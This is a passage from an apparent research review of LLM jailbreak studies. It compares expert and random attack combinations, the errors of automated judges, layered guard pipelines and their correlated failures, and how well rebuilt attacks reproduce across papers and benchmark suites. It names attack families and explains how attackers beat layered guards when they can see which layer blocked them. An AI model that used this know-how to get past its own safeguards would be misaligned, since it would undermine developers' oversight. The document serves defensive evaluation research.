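|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expert attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The tester relied on a small set of effective parts, while the random attacks included many parts that made no difference or reduced the chance of success. Since both sets consist of combinations, this comparison measures the value of choosing parts well, not how much a combination adds to a single good technique.

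Still, breaking the weaker models takes little expertise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search at $24, and says anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching online.

The 385 expert jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 reuse the same parts, so they are not 385 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues go further and conclude that the expert attacks exploited the same weak points as the random ones. Across ten pairs of model and domain, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement), which shows that both did best in the same domains. But this is weak evidence that they work for the same reason, because two unrelated techniques could both do well wherever a company's safeguards are thin.

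### What a score of zero can mean

FAR.AI's judge counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it passed all three automated ratings, for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal.

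In biology, the judge missed 33% of harmful answers, so a perfect attack would be expected to score 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, down from ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The drop may be a real improvement, but the judge's errors could also have left some attacks just below the threshold. The judge probably misses a smaller share of the blatant answers that a strong attack produces, since hundreds of attacks passed in other domains.

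The lack of successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain by the judge's errors, because the gap between them and the other two models is so large. These two models are clearly more resistant to this kind of attack. But finding no successes in 1,000 random draws only rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.3%, so up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be working jailbreaks.

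Claude Fable 5 had also been jailbroken not long before FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, once the problem had been dealt with.

### The jailbreaks that FAR.AI did not find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds shortly before FAR.AI did. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They appeared not to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

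The results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either with its 1,500 attacks.

Access explains part of the difference. FAR.AI sent prompts through the ordinary API and received answers or refusals. The institute had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, between black-box and white-box. It could read the exact wording of the safety policy, the guard model's reasoning about each conversation, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An attacker with this information can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt and why. Nasr and colleagues had found that a record of only success or failure does little to guide a search, and most outsiders get little more than that.

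The two tests also used expertise differently. FAR.AI's tester chose all 500 combinations in advance, without optimising them for any particular model. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target, because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. The institute's testers, however, could keep working on whatever had nearly succeeded. Help Net Security's report on Cisco's tests suggests how much adapting can matter. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations where the attacker adapted. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%.

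OpenAI's automated search suggests that access and computing power may not be enough without skilled people. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further fixes. OpenAI gives no comparable success rate for the institute's jailbreaks, so it isn't certain that they were better, but the institute often needed only hours to develop them.

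Timing also matters, because FAR.AI tested a model with better safeguards than the one the institute had first attacked. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the institute still found universal jailbreaks after each earlier round of repairs and expected further testing to find similar ones.

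OpenAI does not disclose how the institute's jailbreaks worked. They may have combined many techniques or refined a single one, so it is unclear from them which approach finds more. The jailbreaks do show that a broad set of fixed combinations can miss weaknesses that skilled people find quickly when they can see why their attempts fail. An ordinary attacker would lack the institute's view of the safeguards and would probably need longer.

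Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model the institute had tested could be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of protection.

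## Do layered defences hold better than single ones?

A layered defence combines several safeguards, usually so that an attack has to get past all of them. If two guard models each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. In practice, guards often miss the same attacks, and each one adds false alarms, delay and computation. Lu and colleagues layered several methods in AutoDefense but did not measure what each layer contributed. Luo and Han measured this in CASCADE by comparing single defences with combinations.

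### How CASCADE narrows the choice

Luo and Han limited CASCADE to input screening, input rewriting and output screening, three stages that a company can add without retraining its model. Testing every combination of 15 defences against 19 attacks would have been impractical, so they narrowed the choice in four steps.

1. They sorted the attacks into five groups and ran them on six undefended models, with the same number of tries for every attack in a group. They kept five attacks and dropped the whole group of persona prompts, which did worse than plain requests on the newer models.
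2. They measured how much each defence, and each combination within a stage, reduced utility. Only the least damaging went on to the next step.
3. They ran the five attacks against the remaining defences on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and chose the best options in each stage for protection, utility or memory use.
4. They combined these choices across stages and repeated the tests of utility and protection.

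Two of the five attacks, LLM-Adaptive and DSN, add a suffix meant to transfer from one model to another. Luo and Han took the LLM-Adaptive suffix from its developers and generated the DSN suffix themselves on Vicuna and Llama 2, using the DSN developers' code. The third attack is the instruction from Wei and colleagues that forbids the usual wording of refusals. The other two are ReNeLLM and SequentialBreak, a template that disguises the request.

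CASCADE measures protection as the percentage by which a defence reduces an attack's success rate (ASR), averaged over the attacks. A request counts as jailbroken if any of the allowed tries works. Utility is how often a judge model prefers the defended model's answers to a reference model's on ordinary instructions.

### Single defences and combinations

| Defence | Reduction in ASR | Loss of utility |
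|---|---|---|
| **Input guards** | | |
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 70.1% | 6.7% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | 9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 82.3% | 7.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and WildGuard | 94.2% | 9.9% |
| **Input rewriting** | | |
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| **Output guards** | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | 4.1% |
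| WildGuard | 70.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | 7.4% |
| **Across stages** | | |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 7.8% |
| Two input guards, self-reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | 9.2% |

Combinations did better than single defences against these attacks. The best single defence, WildGuard on the input, reduced the ASR by 79.9%. Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard together did slightly better and reduced utility less. Guarding the output as well as the input made little difference to protection. Three input guards gave almost the same protection as two input guards with two output guards, though the four-guard version lost about two percentage points less utility.

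A defence's score on its own poorly predicts how much it adds to other defences. The perplexity filter blocks little besides DSN's gibberish suffixes, but Prompt Guard 2 misses most DSN prompts, so adding the filter raised the reduction from 54.0% to 69.6%. XGuard, an output guard, scored even lower on its own than the filter, at 15.8%, and added only 0.9 points to Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

An extra layer can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Luo and Han added a self-reminder to a pipeline of two input guards and three output guards. On Vicuna, SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 19% to 5%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 5%. On GPT-3.5, SequentialBreak's rate fell from 15% to 6%, while ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 7%. Across both models, ReNeLLM succeeded on ten more requests out of 200, probably too many to be explained by chance alone. Luo and Han warn that rewriting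 a prompt may change how an output guard behaves.

### Why two guards stop fewer attacks than expected

Llama Guard 3 lets through 33.0% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and WildGuard lets through 29.2% when it screens outputs. If their failures were independent, about 9.6% of these attacks (0.330 × 0.292) would get past both, reducing the attack success rate by about 90%. The measured reduction was 83.7%.

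This calculation is only approximate because it multiplies averages taken over different kinds of attack. Suppose two guards both stop every attack of one kind and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Each guard stops 50% of attacks, so the formula predicts that the pair will stop 75%, but the pair still stops only 50%. The formula overestimates the pair whenever both guards do worse on the same kind of attack, even if their mistakes within each kind are unrelated.

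Accounting for this requires a separate prediction for each attack. The table gives these predictions, based on Luo and Han's results averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each figure is the share of attacks successful without defences that still succeed with them.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 5.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
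| DSN | 16.0% | 18.2% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Forbidding refusals | 3.8% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| SequentialBreak | 97.0% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 43.0% | 39.3% | 16.9% | 10.8% |
| Average | 33.0% | 29.2% | 16.4% | 16.3% |

The predicted average now almost matches the measured one, so most of the shortfall from 90% comes from SequentialBreak, which both guards handle badly. But the match is partly a coincidence, because the pair did worse than predicted on the first three attacks and better on the other two.

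The number of tries may explain why the pair did better on SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM, which had 36 and 80 tries per request. One try might get past Llama Guard 3 and another past WildGuard. The request then counts as a failure for each guard alone, but it counts as a failure for the pair only if a single try gets past both.

The worse results on the first three attacks suggest that the guards share some mistakes, but errors by the judge could produce the same results. If the judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful, both guards are right to let it through, but this still counts as a joint failure. Luo and Han compared their judge, HarmBench's classifier, with human labels on a sample chosen to include many doubtful cases. It matched the labels 82% of the time without defences and 90% with them. Such errors matter more as defences improve, because fewer real jailbreaks remain.

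Guards at different stages can also catch the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which check the input, reduced SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 19%. Without them, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which check the output, reduced it to 56%. If the two pairs had failed independently, all four guards together would have reduced the rate to about 11%. The measured rate was 20%, so the output guards added nothing once the input guards were in place.

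### Protection, utility and cost

Luo and Han recommend three pipelines for different priorities. They also tested these pipelines on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 HarmBench requests, most of which they had not used before. The last two rows show how many of 250 harmless but borderline requests each pipeline refused. Without a defence, neither model refused any of these.

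| | Most protective | Lighter | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guards | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard |
| Input rewriting | Self-reminder | None | None |
| Output guards | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | None |
| Total size of guards (parameters) | 43.1 billion | 35.1 billion | 7.1 billion |
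| Added delay | 2.16 seconds | 0.48 seconds | None |
| Loss of utility | 9.2% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Reduction in ASR, older models | 97.4% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
| Reduction in ASR, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Reduction in ASR, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 96.1% | 84.8% |
| Borderline requests refused, GPT-5.4-mini | 7.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Borderline requests refused, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 7.2% | 1.2% |

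Two other combinations reduced the ASR by slightly more on the older models, 98.2% and 97.9%, but cost 14% to 15% of utility.

Nearly all the delay in the most protective pipeline comes from GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict. The same pipeline without it reduced the ASR by 96.7% and added no delay. GuardReasoner therefore adds 0.7 points of protection and about two seconds per answer. Removing it also increased the loss of utility from 9.2% to 10.2%. A pipeline with one guard fewer should not block more ordinary requests, so differences of about a point in utility are probably noise.

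On GPT-5.4-mini, the lighter pipeline let through 3 successful attacks out of 1,000, while the smallest let through 44, nearly all of them ReNeLLM. Their average reductions are still close, at 92.3% and 90.4%, because DSN succeeded on only four requests with no defence, so a single DSN success against the lighter pipeline counted as a 25% failure on that attack.

The two measures of harm to honest users also rank the pipelines differently. The smallest pipeline refused the fewest borderline requests but lost the most utility on ordinary instructions, 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most protective pipeline refused far more borderline requests, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card, but its utility hardly changed on either model. A company whose users often ask about sensitive subjects might reasonably choose a different pipeline than a company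 that runs a general assistant.

Single guards involve similar compromises. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, compared guards on security, efficiency and utility, and found that none was best on all three. They measured efficiency by added delay and memory, and utility by the share of harmless requests blocked. For security, they recorded how many attacks got past the guard and how many also produced a harmful answer. The second figure can be much lower because the model may refuse a request that the guard has allowed. The model's refusal training is therefore already one layer of defence, and a guard may add little protection to a model that refuses most attacks, even if it adds a lot to one that refuses few.

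*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports the same three-way trade-off for six guards for AI agents that control physical machines. It also finds that simply merging different kinds of input, such as text and images, weakened the safety signal.

### Layers that save money

In Luo and Han's pipelines, any guard can block a request. Anthropic arranged its guards differently, so that an inexpensive first guard reads everything and sends only suspicious conversations to a better one. The two arrangements have opposite effects. Let a and b be the shares of attacks that the two guards miss, and f and g the shares of harmless requests that they wrongly flag. If their errors are independent:

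| | Either guard can block | Second guard checks what the first flags |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | a × b | a + (1 − a) × b |
| Harmless requests refused | f + (1 − f) × g | f × g |

Suppose two guards each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. If the system refuses a request when either guard flags it, it misses 1% of attacks and refuses about 2% of harmless requests. If it refuses only when both guards flag the request, it misses 19% of attacks and refuses 0.01% of harmless requests. The second arrangement is safe only if the first guard is very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set their first guard to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed about 10% of all traffic to the second guard.

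The final system combines the two ideas. Its activation probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. A conversation that the probe rates as suspicious can still go ahead if the guard model rates it as safe enough.

The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's earlier pair of separate input and output guards, and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier that came between them. Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced the earlier design in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where it added 23% to the compute needed to run the assistant. If that figure still applied to the version in the comparison, the final system would add less than 1%.

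When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the exchange classifier with a two-stage system, compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. Layering explains only part of that saving, because an updated guard model alone accounted for a factor of 3.

The drop in over-refusal from the original design's 0.38% to the final system's 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The two-stage system refused 0.036% and the final one 0.050%, so adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but made it slightly more likely to refuse.

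Cunningham and colleagues also tested which guards work best together, using about 7,000 conversations from earlier human attacks. They set every guard and combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so no combination could score better just by refusing more. Luo and Han's comparisons lack this control. Averaging the scores of two guard models gave a modest improvement over using one, and averaging a guard model's score with the probe's gave a much larger improvement. The scores of the probe and the guard model were also less closely correlated than those of the two guard models.

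The probe and the guard models had learned from similar data, so the probe's advantage probably comes from reading activations instead of text. This is good evidence that a company gains more from adding a different kind of guard than from adding another of the same kind. However, the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the combined defence.

### The local optimum returns

Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so in the first step they would have dropped any attack that does only moderately well on those models but gets past guards. They considered choosing attacks against particular defences, but thought this would look like picking attacks to make those defences fail. They did not adapt the attacks to the pipelines, and they used the same five in the tests on newer models. The results therefore show that the pipelines work on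 other models and requests, but not against unfamiliar kinds of attack, which were not tested.

Luo and Han also excluded multi-turn attacks, which are a serious problem for guards. Wang and colleagues found that one multi-turn attack, which adapts during the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the guards they tested. Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models too, because attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs, which made it impossible to measure how much an extra guard would help.

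Another problem is that the four steps screen defences individually before combining them. Four of the 15, including SmoothLLM, were dropped for losing too much utility and never tested against an attack. The rest had to do well within their own stage before Luo and Han tried them with defences from other stages. They acknowledge that two defences that look poor separately might work better together than the ones they chose.

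This is the local optimum that Lu and colleagues described, but in a defence pipeline. Luo and Han combined different kinds of defence, as *AutoJailbreak* recommends, but they still improved one part at a time. Two of the 15 defences can serve at either end of the pipeline, which gives 17 possible components and more than 130,000 combinations, even ignoring order. That is too many to test, but testing a few hundred at random, including some with rejected defences, would give an idea of how much the step-by-step search had missed.

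### Does stacking filters solve the underlying problem?

Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 single defences with adaptive attacks, argue that adding more filters "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem". Filters are neural networks, so an attacker can search for text that gets past both the filter and the model. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but give no success rates for the combinations. The four filters they tested were designed mainly for prompt injection, and three were small classifiers built in much the same way, so combining them is a weak test of layering.

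FAR.AI takes a more favourable view of layers. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to several independent layers that would all have had to fail at once. But these models differ from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in many ways besides the number of layers, including how their developers trained them to refuse. FAR.AI did not switch layers off to see which ones mattered, and it used only fixed attacks.

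The closest test, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), supports both views. It put guards on the input and output of an open model. On a set of especially harmful requests, standard attacks never succeeded against the best pipeline, but an attack designed for the layers succeeded on 71%. An attack developed without access to the pipeline still succeeded on 33%. The guards were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept. Layers that stop every standard attack can therefore fail badly against an adapted one, though the 71% doesn't measure how much extra work the second guard caused the attacker.

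How much work a layer adds for an attacker depends partly on what the attacker can see. Suppose two independent layers each stop 99% of tries. An attacker who has to get past both at once by luck needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries on average, while one who can beat each layer separately needs about 100 + 100 = 200. In McKenzie and colleagues' main test, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a try. A company can make it harder to beat the layers separately by giving the same refusal whichever layer responds.

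Anthropic's tests measured the effort of human attackers but did not isolate the effect of layers, because Cunningham and colleagues also changed the model behind the guards from one system to the next. For the two-stage system, they changed the questions and the payments to participants as well.

A decisive test would use the same model throughout and compare the full set of layers with each layer alone and with one larger guard that uses as much computing power as all the layers together, since a company could spend its money on that instead. Every version would have to refuse the same share of harmless requests. Separate teams, using both skilled people and automated search, would attack each version from scratch, and the researchers would record the hours and queries needed to find the first universal jailbreak. They would run the test twice, once with attackers able to see which layer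 had blocked them and once with that information hidden.

If breaking the full set of layers took little more effort than breaking the strongest layer alone, Nasr and colleagues' doubts would apply to layers in general. If it took far more effort than breaking each layer separately and adding up the totals, and more than breaking the larger guard, FAR.AI's explanation would have strong support. Layers that raised the effort from one hour to twenty would still fail Nasr and colleagues' standard for a secure defence, but they would stop many of the attackers a company faces.

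## Do attack results carry over between papers and models?

Most comparisons between attacks rely on published success rates. A published rate is reliable only if another team that follows the same paper gets a similar one, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for another. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (February 2026, revised July 2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues examined both questions by having AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, then running all of them on ten models under one set-up.

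### Rebuilding attacks from their papers

Three agents share the work. A planner reads the paper and writes out the attack's steps, prompts and settings. A coder turns the plan into a program and tests it. An auditor then compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The agents could read the original code for 22 attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. The 30 attacks come from 26 methods, four of which appear in two variants.

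The researchers checked each rebuilt attack by running it on a model that its paper had used, with the same requests and, where practical, the same judge. The table shows the six largest differences from the published success rates, with PAIR and TAP for comparison.

| Attack | Published | Rebuilt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
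| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Across all 30 attacks, the mean difference was only +0.26 percentage points. That figure hides much larger errors because it lets opposite ones cancel. Fourteen rebuilt attacks beat their published rates by a total of 92.5 points, 14 fell short by a total of 84.8, and two matched exactly:

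mean difference = (92.5 − 84.8) / 30 = 0.26

mean absolute gap = (92.5 + 84.8) / 30 = 5.9

Fang and colleagues give the second figure as 5.7, because three of the differences they list do not match the success rates beside them. By either figure, a rebuilt attack's success rate typically differed from the published rate by about six percentage points.

Chance probably explains many of the smaller gaps. More than half of the rebuilt rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the researchers often tested 50 requests. With 50 requests and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A gap of 20 points is too large to explain by chance.

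A one-sided repair step also raised the mean. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and patched the program, and the researchers kept the new version only if it scored at least as high as the old one. Six attacks went through this step, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5. Attacks that overshot by more than 10 points were not corrected. SATA-MLM, for instance, scored higher partly because the agents' version handled retries better, which made it a stronger attack than the one in the paper.

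Comparing success rates is therefore a poor way to tell whether a rebuilt attack is faithful to the original. The researchers also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand and found that all four kept the core method. The rebuilt ReNeLLM differed from the original only in small details, such as a fixed randomness setting, yet its success rate was 13.5 points above the published one.

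### Details that papers leave out

For five attacks, the researchers compared versions built with and without access to the original code. The mean success rate was 66.5% for versions built from the paper alone and 86.3% for those built with the code, compared with a published mean of 77.0%. Code made little difference to two simpler attacks, EquaCode and ABJ, which gained about five percentage points each. SATA-MLM gained 34.8 points, and GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, gained 48.6.

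The code mostly supplied details that the papers had left vague, such as default settings and the exact format of the prompts. Part of these attacks' strength therefore comes from choices that readers of the papers would not know about. But the average gain of about 20 points probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose some of the five attacks for having beaten their published rates by a wide margin.

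Across the full set, the difference is in the same direction but smaller. The eight attacks that the agents rebuilt without code averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the other 22 averaged 2.0 points above theirs. For three of the eight, GPT-4o also replaced human judges, so missing code may not explain the whole shortfall.

A failed attempt to reproduce an attack may also be the fault of whoever made the attempt. Replacing the planner's model with Kimi K2.5 cut GTA's success rate from 100% to 46%. The rate was 94% with no planner, so a bad plan lowered it more than having no plan did.

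If researchers rebuild an older attack from its paper and miss a few settings, their new attack may beat only a weakened version of it. An arrow between the two attacks in a dependency graph would then show an improvement that came from errors in the rebuilt version.

### What the shared code shows

In Jailbreak Foundry, an average of 82.5% of the code needed to run an attack comes from a shared library. It would be easy to read this as evidence that most attacks are variations on one idea, but the library contains testing machinery. It sends prompts to models, retries failed calls, and keeps logs and records of costs. The researchers count all 2,014 lines of it towards every attack, so for an attack with L lines of its own,

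shared portion = 2,014 / (2,014 + L)

This gives 95% for DeepInception, a fixed template with 101 lines, and 59% for GTA, which has 1,385 lines. Adding a thousand lines of logging to the library would raise both figures without making the attacks more similar.

Rebuilding attacks from existing code cut their total length from 22,714 lines to 9,549, mainly by replacing each project's own testing code. The code that carries out the attack shrank only from 218 lines to 202 for ReNeLLM and stayed at 18 for DeepInception.

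*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to look for shared ideas. Its software builds attacks from four kinds of component, which select prompts, alter them, discard unpromising ones and judge the responses. For example, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM both use the components that rephrase a prompt and change its style. Counting such overlaps would partly show how attacks resemble one another, but not which attack borrowed from which.

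### The same attack on different models

For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench and judging the responses with GPT-4o. Average success rates ranged from 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The averages hide serious weaknesses to particular attacks. On GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded, but Mousetrap, which hides a request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded 82% of the time. RTS succeeded 51% of the time, and the two together account for about half of the successes on that model. A developer who left out these two attacks would have measured an average of 5%.

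Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on another. JAIL-CON-CIT, the attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1, succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that write the request as code, a database query or an equation averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers suggest that companies train commercial assistants to be helpful with structured requests, which makes them more vulnerable to such attacks. They did not test this explanation, and only three of the attacks are of this kind.

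Even the ranking of search strategies changed. Some attacks generate many candidates at random and keep any that work, while others use the target model's responses to improve the next attempt.

| Target | Repeated sampling | Search with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 26.8% |

JAIL-CON is largely responsible for the reversal. Only five attacks use repeated sampling, and two of them are JAIL-CON variants, which reached 90% and 94% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. So individual attacks clearly do better on some models than on others, but there is little evidence that GPT-5.1 is especially vulnerable to repeated sampling in general.

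The choice of attacks also affects how the models compare. For 19 of the 30 attacks, the team tried to match a published result on GPT-4o. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work on the model they tested, which probably helps explain the high average of 74.5% on GPT-4o. Each attack also kept the settings from its own paper, so some used far more queries and text than others.

### What shared test suites hold fixed

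Several test suites run many attacks under common conditions, but each holds different things constant. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same small model to write prompts for every attack that needs such a model. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a new set of requests and a large collection of judges. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds the requests, the helper model and the judge constant.

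| Suite | Attacks and models | Requests | Helper model for attacks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | 11 attacks, 10 models | AdvBench | Settings from each paper | Verdict of GPT-4 Turbo |
| PandaGuard | 19 attacks, 49 models | One common set | Llama-3.1-8B | Score of 10 out of 10 from a model judge |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 attacks, 14 models | 342 new or filtered requests | Configurable | Verdicts of 19 judges |
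| OpenRT | 37 attacks, 20 models | HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score of 5 out of 5 from GPT-4o mini |
| Jailbreak Foundry | 30 attacks, 10 models | AdvBench | Settings from each paper | Verdict of GPT-4o |

Using the same helper model for every attack prevents an attack from scoring higher just because its developers had a better one. But it puts attacks that rely on a capable helper at a disadvantage compared with fixed templates, which need none. Keeping each paper's settings lets every attack run as its developers intended, but the attacks are then compared on unequal terms.

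Query budgets are especially hard to equalise. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adopted a common definition of a "step" because the term means a round of optimisation for GCG but a query to the target for TAP. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls and used 9.4 million tokens but succeeded on only 11% of requests, while several template attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens.

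Because the suites differ in so many ways, they often give different success rates for the same attack on the same model. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 64% in Jailbreak Foundry and 20% in EasyJailbreak, although both suites use AdvBench and are meant to follow the original paper. TAP's success rate on GPT-5.1 is 0% in Jailbreak Foundry and 23.5% in OpenRT.

Results for whole models can differ even more. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded less than 3% of the time on average in PandaGuard, compared with 74.5% in Jailbreak Foundry. The two suites use different attacks, and PandaGuard uses a weak helper and a strict threshold for success, so neither figure is a general measure of GPT-4o's safety.

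The choice of judge alone can completely change a result. When Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the same set of Vicuna's responses to GCG, the success rates ranged from 0% to 95%. The suite's headline figure for that attack, 58%, is the average across all 19 judges, so a rule that checks only a response's opening words counts as much as a leading language model.

Testing attacks under the same conditions also cannot correct for a faulty copy of an attack. In OpenRT, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of requests with Mistral Large 3 but on at most 21.5% with each of the other 19 models. On DeepSeek-R1 it succeeded on only 0.5%, while several simple templates reached 99%. A mistake in the program or its settings seems more likely than unusually good defences against this one attack. OpenRT does not compare its versions of attacks with published results, although doing so would have made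 such problems easier to spot.

### Why a single dependency graph can mislead

Lu and colleagues used one set of arrows for all models, although the order of PAIR and TAP changed from model to model in their own results. These success rates from TeleAI-Safety show a much larger reversal:

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 56% |
| OpenAI o1 | 52% | 10% |
| Average | 33% | 33% |

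The averages suggest that the attacks are equally good, but on each model one leads the other by 42 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it by comparing the two leads:

interaction = (56 − 14) − (10 − 52) = 84 points

If o1 were harder or easier to attack than GPT-5 by the same number of points for every attack, the interaction between attack and model would be zero. Across the 14 models in TeleAI-Safety, PAIR did better than TAP on seven, TAP did better on six, and the two tied on one.

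Some rankings are more stable, but even one that holds for every model in one suite can reverse in another. In OpenRT, PAIR beat TAP on 17 of 20 models, and TAP's three leads were all under four points. X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all 20, which seems to justify an arrow between them. But Crescendo beat X-Teaming when Zhang and colleagues tested conversational attacks on GPT-4o under equal conditions. X-Teaming's lead in OpenRT is not obviously due to a larger budget, because Crescendo used more tokens there on GPT-5.2. The results may differ because of the helper model, the judge or implementation details.

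A more useful graph would label each arrow with the model, judge and budget used, and would separate historical descent from performance. Researchers could then look for arrows that hold across most changes of model, judge and budget. This would need far more tests than Lu and colleagues ran, but shared suites have made such tests much easier to run.

### Predicting a model's vulnerability from its answers

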